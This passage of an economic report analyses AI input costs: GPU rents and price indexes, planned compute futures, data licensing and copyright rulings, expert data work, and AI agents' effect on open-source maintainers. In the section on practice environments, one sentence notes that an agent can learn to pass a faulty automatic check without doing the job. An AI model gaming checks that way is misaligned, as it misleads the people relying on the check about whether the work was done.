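| SemiAnalysis one-year contracts | Monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, checked against actual deals | $2.00 to $2.70 (March 2026) |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Weighted average of market prices, blended with the contract survey | $2.80 (March 2026) |
| Transaction index reported by EconoTimes | Completed neocloud rentals, with more weight on large ones | $2.74 (October 2026) |
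| Sarı | Median of posted on-demand prices across providers | $3.92 (November 2026) |

Averages of posted prices also depend on which sellers they include. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that the largest cloud companies left their list prices almost unchanged in 2025 while smaller rivals cut theirs. In early November 2026, posted prices for renting an H200 ran from $2.09 an hour at one small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, though these offers differ in more than price.

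S&P Global's Platts division, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, began publishing them for computing power on December 1. Every day, it assesses on-demand and interruptible rental prices for four types of Nvidia chip. It quotes each price per GPU-hour and per million output tokens, for a total of 16 price series (吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*).

### How far rents rose

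In 2023, H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour and climbed above $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. They then fell for about two years as more chips arrived. In late 2025 most people in the market expected the cheaper-to-run Blackwell chips to push rents down further, but one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 an hour. That was still less than in 2023, when one-year contracts usually cost about $2.65 to $3.40.

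By late October 2026, H100 rents were up about 35% since January, B200 rents about 120% and H200 rents about 160%, according to data from the price-index company Ornn that the investment firm a16z cited. Rents have clearly risen, but estimates of how much differ a lot, for example for the B200.

| Data for the B200 | Period in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn, quoted by the investor Tunguz (2026) | Early March to late April | +114%, from $2.31 to $4.95 |
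| Ornn, cited by a16z | January to late October | About +120% |
| Ornn, in 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) | Early September to early December | +40%, from $6.38 to $8.92 |
| Silicon Data, immediate hire | May to November | +28% |
| Silicon Data, 12-month contracts | May to November | +22% |
| Silicon Data, 24-month contracts | May to November | +14% |

The Ornn figures are hard to reconcile because a rise from $2.31 to $8.92 is about 286%, not 120%. Either rents fell sharply between January and March or the figures come from different Ornn series. Silicon Data's figures, reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, suggest a slower rise, with prices for immediate hire increasing faster than the contract prices most customers pay.

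Not every chip became more expensive. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median posted price of chips designed before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour. Many of these chips have too little memory for large models, so they are a poor substitute for H100s even when H100s are scarce.

Sarı also reports that the median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but that comparison exaggerates the increase. The $5.45 is the midpoint between the prices of two of the group's four chips, AMD's MI300X at $2.92 and the B200 at $7.99. The median can therefore rise when providers start listing more expensive chips, even if none of them raises its prices.

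### Do rents jump when labs release new models?

Tunguz reports that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 rents, and suggests that new models need the extra memory on new chips. A link between releases and rents is plausible, because better models attract more use. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the shortage in early 2026 to coding agents, especially Claude Code, and to image and video generation. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter.

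However, releases and jumps can easily match by chance. If a major release comes every four weeks and any jump in the following two weeks counts as a match, half of all jumps will match even if releases have no effect. Tunguz concedes that the correlation is imperfect and that supply shocks matter too.

The timing is also ambiguous. Tunguz dates the widening gap between B200 and H200 rents from the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but SemiAnalysis saw one-year H100 contracts pass $2 in late January. A lab may rent extra chips before a release, which would raise rents before the launch. It may also delay a release until it has enough chips.

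Several other things happened in the same months:

- Memory became much more expensive. Server makers raised their prices by even more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud operators postponed or abandoned new clusters.
- Anthropic, OpenAI and newer labs raised a lot of money, which let them bid for chips whether or not they had a new model.
- New Blackwell clusters took months to arrive. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.
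- Renters kept chips they might otherwise have given up, because they feared they could not get them back.

Cryptocurrency mining could also raise rents for cheap consumer cards, if their owners can earn more from mining than from renting them out. Mining is unlikely to explain the price of a B200.

An event study, like those done on share prices, could separate some of these causes. Researchers would choose which model releases to study before looking at rental prices, and would include models that attracted few users. They would need daily prices from completed rentals of one type of chip for one rental length. SemiAnalysis' composite would be unsuitable because it excludes implausibly large jumps, fills gaps with old prices and blends in survey results gradually, all of which could hide a sudden change.

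Researchers would also need a comparison chip, perhaps the older A100, that faces the same supply problems but is poorly suited to the new model. They would repeat the comparison for random dates and leave out weeks with a large chip delivery, a fundraising round or a new export rule. They would also check whether token use rose before rents did, since a release that customers ignore should not make chips scarcer.

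### Why rents rose while supply grew

The supply of computing power grew fast throughout this period. Epoch AI estimates that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every nine months. More efficient models and software raised the capacity to run agents 4.6-fold.

By a rough calculation, customers must have come to want about 3.7 times as much computing work at any given price for rents to rise while capacity grew 4.6-fold. Suppose rents rose 35%, as they did for the H100, while each GPU-hour did 1.8 times as much work. The computing cost of a given job then fell by 25%, which would raise use by only about 26% at a price elasticity of 0.8. Higher demand must account for the rest of the growth in use. The calculation combines slightly different periods and treats the H100 as typical, but even with flat rents, demand would have had to grow almost threefold.

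Total capacity is also a poor guide to how many chips other customers can rent. Suppose large labs hold 80 of the world's 100 chips on long contracts, which leaves 20 for everyone else. If the total doubles to 200 but the labs then hold 185, everyone else has only 15. Something like this happened in early 2026, when large labs took most of the new clusters, kept renewing their leases on older Hopper chips and also rented on shorter contracts.

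Even the biggest labs ran short of computing power. Tunguz quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that the company was giving up projects for lack of it. In mid-2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20%, citing supply and demand, according to the newsletter ARPU.

Higher rents and cheaper tokens reduce the margins of firms that rent chips to sell tokens. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that the industry already spends more on providing AI than customers pay for it, and that the gap is growing. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A firm that paid the current rent and sold at those prices would need to get 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour to keep the same margin, and an efficiency gain of 1.8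 times a year is much too slow for that.

Labs pay less than current rents on most of their chips because they signed many of their contracts when rents were lower. Rising rents therefore raise their computing bills gradually, as they renew old leases and add new ones. A small company that hosts open-weight models on short-term rentals is more exposed because it pays the higher rent almost at once and competes with dozens of companies selling the same models.

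### Where the money goes

Chip owners whose contracts end soon gain first from higher rents, because they can sign new contracts at the higher price. 中财网 reports that a cloud company could recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months at early December's rents. Nine months of continuous rental at $8.92 an hour brings in about $59,000. At September's rent of $6.38, collecting that much would have taken more than a year.

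Owners who have signed long contracts gain much less. SemiAnalysis estimates that a neocloud typically locks in an annual return of 10–20% on a large four- or five-year deal. That is a reasonable profit but includes little scarcity rent, and if rental prices keep rising, the lab that signed the lease benefits.

Nvidia could take more of the money by raising its prices. A nine-month payback suggests that some buyers would pay more, at least if they expected high rents to last. Cloud companies probably don't expect them to last, and Nvidia has been backing their purchases with guarantees of up to $118 billion. If rents collapsed, Nvidia might sell fewer chips and also have to cover some of these companies' losses.

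Memory makers have already raised their prices. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were far higher than a year earlier, about four times as high for LPDDR5 and five times for DDR5. AI servers need memory and new production takes time, so memory makers could profit from the shortage. Server makers also gained, by raising their prices by more than their costs had risen.

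Electricity is a much smaller part of the rent. A 50-megawatt cluster with 24,000 Blackwell chips uses 50,000 kilowatt-hours an hour, which costs $5,000 at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $10 per GPU-hour, close to what large customers pay SpaceX, the cluster earns $240,000 an hour. Electricity is therefore about 2% of the rent, and the owner could afford to pay twice the assumed price.

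A delayed power connection costs a data centre's owner far more than high electricity prices do. If the same cluster opens a month late, its owner loses about $175 million in rent. The research firm 451 Research estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to run the AI servers it expects manufacturers to ship. Owners of sites that already have power can therefore charge a premium, even if electricity stays cheap.

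### Computing futures

A futures contract lets a buyer fix a price now for a later date. Suppose a startup will need 1,000 B200s for 30 days next June, or 720,000 GPU-hours, and buys futures at $9 an hour. If rents rise to $12, the startup pays its cloud provider $2.16 million more than planned but earns the same amount on the futures, so its net cost is still $9 an hour. The net cost is also $9 if rents fall to $6, because the startup loses on the futures what it saves on rent.

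Chip owners and lenders that accept chips as collateral could use futures to protect themselves against falling rents. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* describes a lack of tools for pricing and managing this risk, which leaves many lenders relying on a guarantee from a large cloud company.

Futures would not fully protect the startup. They pay out according to an index, so if the startup's provider charges $12 while the index rises only to $11, the startup still pays $10 an hour. The wide gaps between existing price measures make this a serious risk. Futures that pay out in cash also don't supply chips, and in early 2026 many customers could not find chips at any price. The price-data company Silicon Data found that some companies were paying more for long contracts than for on-demand hire (SiliconANGLE (2026)), possibly because long contracts
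 secured a supply of chips.

The Chicago exchange operator CME planned to launch futures on October 5, 2026, based on Silicon Data's indexes of H100 and B200 GPU rental prices. In September the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, extended its review to November 9. Most rental prices are set in private contracts, and the regulator wanted to know whether the indexes were representative and whether a large cloud company or lab could manipulate them (金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026)).

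ICE, a rival exchange operator, has also announced plans for GPU futures but has given no date, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*. By late October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to a request for comment, and exchanges were still preparing their contracts, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

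People can already trade on chip rents on Kalshi, an exchange where customers bet on future events. It was offering a product similar to CME's by August, as Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*. A small market like this may help people forecast rents, but a company hedging thousands of chips needs other traders willing to take equally large positions.

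### The case for falling rents

The clearest sign of a turn in prices came in late November, when SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12. Its largest customers already paid about that much, so smaller customers no longer pay a premium for scarce chips. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

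Parekh reports that Ornn's indexes had also fallen from their recent peaks, by 24% for the B300, 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* later described a sudden excess of supply, and brokers told the outlet that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.

Part of this may be temporary. New US rules restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, so the owners of some chips in Southeast Asia need new customers. 中财网 describes the effect as a small one-off fall in on-demand prices in an otherwise stable market. B200 rents rose 4.7% in the week to November 28, while B300 rents fell 5.7% (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)). Anthropic may also have given up its H200s because it has newer chips,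 in which case the decision would be weak evidence about its total demand.

A lasting fall in chip rents would probably require demand to grow more slowly. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Shipments would therefore grow faster in 2026 (61%) than in 2027 (43%), yet rents rose in 2026. But Phillips reports that growth in companies' AI spending has slowed sharply, especially among the heaviest users, because token prices have fallen and cheap models can do much of their work. If spending grows more slowly than the supply of chips, rents will fall even if people use more tokens than ever.

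The first H100 boom ended in much the same way. Investors financed more chips because rents were high, deliveries ran late, and rents fell once the chips arrived. This time, a shortage of data centres with power could keep some new chips idle, which would slow the fall in rents for chips already in use but leave the owners of idle chips earning nothing from them.

Contract prices suggest that renters expect rents to ease. Suppose that in May 2026 a B200 cost $5 an hour on both 12-month and 24-month contracts. After the 22% and 14% increases in Silicon Data's figures, a customer in November would pay $6.10 an hour for one year or an average of $5.70 over two. The two-year price implies $5.30 an hour in the second year, 6% more than in May. The second year is cheaper partly because the chip will be older and competing with newer models by 2028.

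## The price of data

A publisher can license the same archive to ten AI labs and still have it, whereas a chip's owner can rent out each hour of use only once. A surge in demand therefore soon makes chips scarce, but data becomes expensive only if buyers can't find something similar elsewhere and can't copy it without paying. The four main kinds of data that labs use differ in both respects.

| Kind of data | Who sells it | What sets the price | What a buyer could use instead |
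|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Website owners, if anyone asks them | Usually free; some sites charge for each page a crawler fetches | Other sites, or copies that someone has already collected |
| Licensed archives | News and book publishers, forums | Private negotiation over a fixed fee or a payment per use | A rival archive, or books bought in a shop |
| Work made to order | Experts, mostly through firms such as Mercor | Hourly pay plus the firm's margin | Automatic checks, or another model's judgement |
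| Private company records | The company that holds them, which seldom sells | Usually no separate price | Similar records from another company, or simulated ones |

### Why a second archive is worth less

Suppose a lab would earn an extra $20 million by licensing either of two large news archives, but only $23 million by licensing both, because they cover mostly the same events. Once the lab has licensed one archive, the other is worth only $3 million to it.

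The overlap lowers the price of both archives. If each publisher asks for $3 million, the lab licenses both and gains $17 million after paying for them. If one publisher asks for $4 million instead, it loses the sale, because the lab would gain only $16 million from licensing both archives but $17 million from licensing just the cheaper one. A single owner of both archives could ask for almost $23 million for the pair.

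Publishers therefore have a reason to act together. The New York Times has joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Common standards are not the same as a common price, which competition law would probably forbid.

Some data sets make each other more valuable. X-rays are of limited use for training without the diagnoses, so a lab that has licensed one set will pay more for the other.

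More text of the same kind adds little, even when only one seller has it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that the part of a model's prediction error that depends on data shrinks in proportion to D^−0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the data removes about 18% of that part, while adding a newspaper archive of 1 billion tokens to a collection of 10 trillion removes less than 0.003%. The formula doesn't account for what the text contains, though, and a lab that pays for a newspaper usually wants the particular facts in it.

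### What publishers and websites charge

The best-known news licence is News Corp's with OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 the same newspaper reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the small publisher Man of Many, calls the News Corp deal an exception that misleads the rest of the industry. Many deals have no public price, including Condé Nast's multi-year licence with Meta (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, 2026).

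Reddit's accounts give a better idea of what a large forum can earn. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026), including $847 million from advertising (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). The remaining $48 million or so includes Reddit's data licences with AI companies. That is about 37 cents per daily user for the quarter, compared with $6.50 from advertising. The reported growth rates imply that this other revenue was roughly $35 million a year earlier, so it is growing, but more slowly than advertising.

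What publishers sell to AI companies has also changed in the past two years. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). A lab gains little from training on the same archive again, but a chatbot needs new information every day to answer questions about the news.

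For years, Anthropic relied on fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. It first paid a news publisher in November 2026, when it signed a deal with the Associated Press (AP). *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) connects the change to election night, when the AP's vote counts are hard to replace. Axios is preparing news feeds for AI models and agents (Peterson, 2026, *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents*). Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts, so anyone may repeat a result once it is public. A publisher can therefore charge a high price for a new fact only for a short time, and has to keep finding more.

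This also changes how buyers pay. Yahoo is the first customer of a collective licence that pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product uses and whether the product credits them (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). A publisher may earn less when the product uses an article only to check a fact. Payment by use suits a buyer that doesn't know which articles it will need, but a publisher whose work seldom appears in answers could earn almost nothing.

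Websites can also charge crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began testing a system that lets a site set a price per page. If a crawler has not agreed to pay, the site returns a message with the price instead of the page. At half a cent a page, a lab that fetched 2 million pages would owe $10,000.

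The price a site posts for its data is weak evidence of what it earns, because AI labs can refuse to pay it. Much of the older web is available for free in Common Crawl, a public collection of pages, so sites are most likely to succeed in charging for pages that change often. A site that blocks a crawler can also lose readers the crawler would have sent it.

### What experts earn

Labs increasingly pay specialists to create new data. These specialists write difficult problems, grade a model's answers and explain what a good answer would contain. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, researchers and other professionals for this work. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). AI developers supplied 91% of that revenue.

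Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue, or roughly $410 million in six months, to its contractors. It said in late 2025 that they earned $85 an hour on average. At that rate, $410 million would have paid for about 4.8 million hours of work, equivalent to about 4,600 people working full time for six months.

Mercor's gross margin was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, far below the 80% to 90% usual at established software companies. A publisher can sell a second licence at almost no cost, but Mercor has to pay someone for each new piece of work. It also competes with Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. While raising money, Mercor told investors to expect a margin of 56% by 2030.

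Revenue growth is good evidence that labs want more expert work, but not that an hour of that work has become more expensive. Many lawyers could do a few hours of grading in the evening, so higher demand may mostly bring in more people, as in the earlier example of testers with a high supply elasticity. Pay should rise most in fields where few people can tell whether an answer is right.

Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody runs Mercor and made this argument while announcing a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion, about ten times its annualised revenue in June. Demand could also fall, because once a model grades contracts as well as a lawyer does, a lab no longer needs the lawyer for that task, and Mercor has to find harder work that labs still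 want.

Mercor's customers also have a lot of bargaining power because there are so few of them. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa) reports that the company is now looking for new customers in Asia, including Chinese model developers.

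Practice environments may reduce the need for human grading. A practice environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, with tasks for an agent and an automatic check of the result. If an expert paid $85 an hour spends ten hours building a task, the task costs $850, and an agent can attempt it 10,000 times without the expert being paid again. If a person paid the same rate spent six minutes grading each attempt, the grading would cost $85,000.

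The saving depends on a sound check, because an agent can learn to pass a faulty one without doing the job. A task also stops being useful for training once the agent solves it every time. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs them. Mercor will probably still need experts to invent the tasks, but fewer to grade answers.

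### What it costs to refuse to pay

A lab that can lawfully train on a book without permission will pay little for a licence. The most a lab will pay depends on the cost of getting a copy, the chance of losing in court and the damages it would then owe. Suppose a lab can buy and scan a book for $30, and expects a 10% chance that a court will make it pay $3,000 for training on it. Training without a licence would cost the lab $330 on average. If the chance rises to 50%, the average cost rises to $1,530, and the publisher can ask for much more.

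In the United States, a court can award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Four recent events have changed what labs can expect to pay.

| Event | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling in the authors' suit against Anthropic, June 2025 | Training on the books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not | Whether higher courts agree |
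| Ruling in the authors' suit against Meta, June 2025 | Meta won, because the authors offered too little evidence of harm | Whether authors with better evidence would win |
| Anthropic settlement, final approval July 2026 | $1.5 billion for past use of pirated books | The law on training, and the price of any future licence |
| Third Circuit ruling against ROSS, September 2026 | Copying legal summaries to build a direct competitor was not fair use | Whether training a generative model is fair use |

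Anthropic's settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the sum was too small. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the legal minimum of $750 a book, and more than $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement.

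Anthropic paid the $3,000 per book because of how it had obtained the copies, not because it had trained on them. In 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them. Under that ruling, a lab can buy a book and scan it instead of paying for a licence. At $30 each, buying and scanning all 482,000 books would have cost Anthropic about $14.5 million, or 1% of the settlement.

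Some buyers have paid more than that anyway. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500, half of a $5,000 fee, for each book they let an unnamed technology company train on for three years. The company was presumably paying for legal certainty as well as the text.

Judge Vince Chhabria decided the Meta case two days after Alsup's ruling and warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He was most concerned that a model could flood the market with competing works and reduce sales of the originals, an argument Alsup did not accept. The evidence varies by market. Human artists lost sales on the stock-image site, but sales of human-written e-books held up. Neither finding would be enough for a court, because neither study shows that training on particular works caused harm.

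Judges also disagree about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. Alsup and Chhabria both said no. If it did count, every unpaid use would harm the owner by definition. The trial court in the ROSS case took the other view in February 2025, finding that ROSS had affected Thomson Reuters' right to sell its data for training, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). The disagreement matters for prices because, if courts count lost fees, each new licence helps publishers that have not yet been paid by providing evidence that buyers exist.

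ROSS Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 practice questions and answers, many using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The trial court found infringement for 2,243 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves held for the Third Circuit that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. The judges called that use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

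This was the first ruling by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. But ROSS's system only retrieved passages from court opinions and did not generate text. Jahner (2026) adds in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the headnotes were less creative than the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that ROSS competed more directly with the copyright owner. The ruling binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, while judges in California and New York are hearing the largest suits. Lawyers still expect to test its reasoning in those suits soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

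A direct competitor may be unable to buy data at any price. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS obtained the headnotes through a contractor after being refused a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. An owner that expects to lose subscribers to the buyer's product will want a fee larger than those losses, which the buyer may be unable to pay. General AI labs more often find owners willing to sell. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Brazilian newspaper Folha had ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal.

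### What generated data can replace

Labs can also train models on synthetic data, which is material written by a model. At $1.50 per million tokens, the $85 that pays an expert for an hour buys about 57,000 exercises of 1,000 tokens each. Many of those exercises will be wrong or repetitive, so their value depends on how cheaply the lab can throw out the bad ones. A lab can automatically test a program by running it and check a mathematical proof with a proof checker, but no software can reliably check whether legal advice was wise.

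Synthetic data can also narrow a model's knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model trains only on the previous generation's output, rare cases disappear first and quality then declines. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the decline doesn't keep growing if developers keep the original human data and add generated data to it. Labs therefore have good reason to keep the human text they have, but less reason to buy more of the same kind.

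Distilling a rival's model gives a lab some of the benefit of data it never bought. If one lab spends $100 million on expert answers about tax law, a competitor can ask the finished model tax questions and train on its replies. Labs' terms of use usually forbid this but are difficult to enforce. When a competitor does this, the first lab's exclusive data keeps it ahead for months rather than years.

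Generated text has a mixed effect on data prices because it is a cheap substitute for ordinary prose but also makes human writing harder to find. Most new e-books now contain some AI text, so a lab that wants human prose has to filter what it collects or license an archive from before 2022. Cheap generated text should reduce demand for the data it can replace, but it may increase demand for complementary data needed to check or update it, such as the vote counts for an election report.

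### Do private records protect a business?

Investors often call a company's private data a moat, meaning an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. The argument combines two uses of data. An AI agent handling a refund needs the record of that customer's order, which another company's data can't replace. A company might also train a model on a million past refunds to make better decisions, but training on another retailer's million refunds could produce much the same result.

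Bloomberg tried the second use in 2023, when it trained a model on 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from its own archives. Later that year Li and colleagues compared published results on financial tasks and found that GPT-4, a general model, did better than Bloomberg's on most of them. Bloomberg's model had beaten general models of similar size, so the financial text was useful, but not enough to make up for the advantage of GPT-4, which was probably much larger and which any competitor could rent.

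Research from before generative AI found limits to the value of more data. Bajari and colleagues (2019), some of whom worked for Amazon, found that a longer history for each product made Amazon's sales forecasts more accurate, with diminishing returns, but data on more products did not. Chiou and Tucker (2017) found little sign that search results got worse when search engines kept users' data for less time. Both studies concern companies that already had enormous amounts of data. A hospital with the only good records of a rare disease could have a much more durable advantage.

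The best-documented case of a competitor copying private data is ROSS Intelligence's use of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tool on the headnotes. It argued in court that because of ROSS it had lost subscribers, licence fees and the benefit of being the only company able to train on them, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Holding the headnotes did not keep ROSS out of the market, and some law firms switched to it. ROSS closed in 2021, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. Thomson Reuters's protection came from copyright, which covers most companies' sales records and support tickets much less.

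Companies with records like these have to rely on secrecy, contracts and the difficulty of switching suppliers. Switching is getting easier, as Snowflake's AI-assisted migrations show. Foody wants companies to train open-weight models on their own data instead of renting a general one, and Mercor's customers include Citi and the business-spending company Ramp. But Mercor earned only about $55 million from customers other than model developers in the first half of 2026. So far it earns ten times as much from labs improving general models, though some companies may be training models on their own data themselves or through other suppliers.

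## Open-source code and public answers as unpaid inputs

AI labs pay experts for some of their training data, but coding models also learned a great deal from work that programmers gave away. Much of it is open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. Programmers also answered each other's questions on public sites, above all Stack Overflow. New programs still depend on this free work, whether people or agents write them. According to Learner's *Someone else's code*, the Financial Times app uses more than 2,000 open-source packages.

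### How maintainers are repaid

A maintainer keeps a package working by fixing faults, reviewing other people's changes and adapting the code as devices and browsers change. Few maintainers charge users, but many get something back. A popular package can lead to a job, as it did for Learner, who joined the Financial Times soon after releasing a free tool that traces the paths of rivers. Some maintainers sell consulting, a hosted version or extra features for large companies. Users also report faults and send corrections, which saves the maintainer work. The package's documentation matters commercially because it is where many users first learn what the maintainer sells.

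These rewards can be small even for very successful projects. The core of cURL, a program for moving data over the internet, has more than 20 billion installations by its maintainers' estimate. More than 3,000 people have contributed to cURL, but its creator, Daniel Stenberg, has long been the only one working on it full time.

### A model of use without visits

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to these rewards when AI agents choose and install the packages. In vibe coding, a person describes a program and has an agent write it, often without learning which packages it contains.

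Developers in the model bear the cost of writing a package before they know how good it is. They earn a fixed reward, in money or reputation, for every user who deals with the package directly, and they publish it only if the total reward will cover the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. Each user picks the package that suits them best, so users gain from a wider choice as well as from better packages.

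Developers also use existing packages to build new ones, which gives this relation for the cost of a new package:

Φ = κ^(1−β) × U^(−β)

Here Φ is the cost of developing one package, κ is the cost of labour, and U is the usefulness of existing software, which depends on the number of packages, their quality and how easy they are to use. The paper sets β, the share of software in production, at 1/3. This makes the exponent 2/3 on κ and −1/3 on U, so doubling U cuts the cost of a new package by 21%. Lower costs attract more developers, whose packages make the next ones cheaper still. When developers leave, costs rise and more developers leave.

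Suppose that after picking a package, 70% of users have an agent work with it and the rest work with it directly. At the paper's preferred values, having the option to use an agent makes software about 50% more useful, which lowers the cost of developing a package by 12%. But if only direct users reward maintainers, the average reward per user falls by 70%. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and to one where only developers use agents.

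| Change when agents handle 70% of use | Only developers use agents | Everyone uses agents, and only direct users reward maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Packages written | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

In the last column, users lose although agents make each package easier to use, because they have far fewer packages to choose from.

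The model keeps the total number of users fixed, but a maintainer can lose income even while use grows. Suppose a package has 1,000 users who all read its documentation and bring in $10 each, for a total of $10,000. If agents double the number of users to 2,000 but 70% of them never visit the documentation, the other 600 bring in $6,000. If agents instead raise the number of users to 4,000, 1,200 visit and the maintainer earns $12,000. The model therefore probably overstates the losses if AI brings many new people into programming.

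### When the prediction fails

In the model, users lose only if using a package directly and using it through an agent are closer substitutes than two different packages are. This is plausible, because the same code runs either way. If many people got far more out of one way than the other, having both options could be worth more to them than the packages they lost.

Agents might also do much of the maintainer's work. In the model, the number of published packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of publishing and upkeep. If agents cut that cost by 70%, developers would publish as many packages as before, despite the 70% fall in the reward.

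Finally, somebody could pay maintainers for use through agents. Koren and colleagues calculate that if 70% of use goes through agents, maintainers' average reward can fall by only 11% before fewer developers write packages. If all income depends on use, each person who uses a package through an agent must bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. If people using agents bring in nothing, 84% of maintainers' income must come from sources that don't depend on use, such as company contracts and grants.

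Those figures are needed to keep as many developers as before, but users don't need that many. By the same formulas, users would be as well off as before if people working through agents brought in about 35% as much as direct users, because easier use would make up for the narrower choice.

The paper examines three remedies. Maintainers could earn more from licences and services that don't rely on visits. Foundations, companies and governments could give more. Organisations already contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year, mostly as employees' time. AI companies could also share subscription revenue according to which packages their agents load. If an AI company had 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month and shared 1% of that revenue, a package with 0.1% of the use would earn $2,000 a month.

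Revenue sharing would need agreement among the AI companies, because a company that paid alone would bear a cost its rivals avoided. It could also attract fraud. People already use software to play AI-generated songs and collect the royalties, and they could just as easily have agents load worthless packages for a share of the revenue.

### What maintainers report

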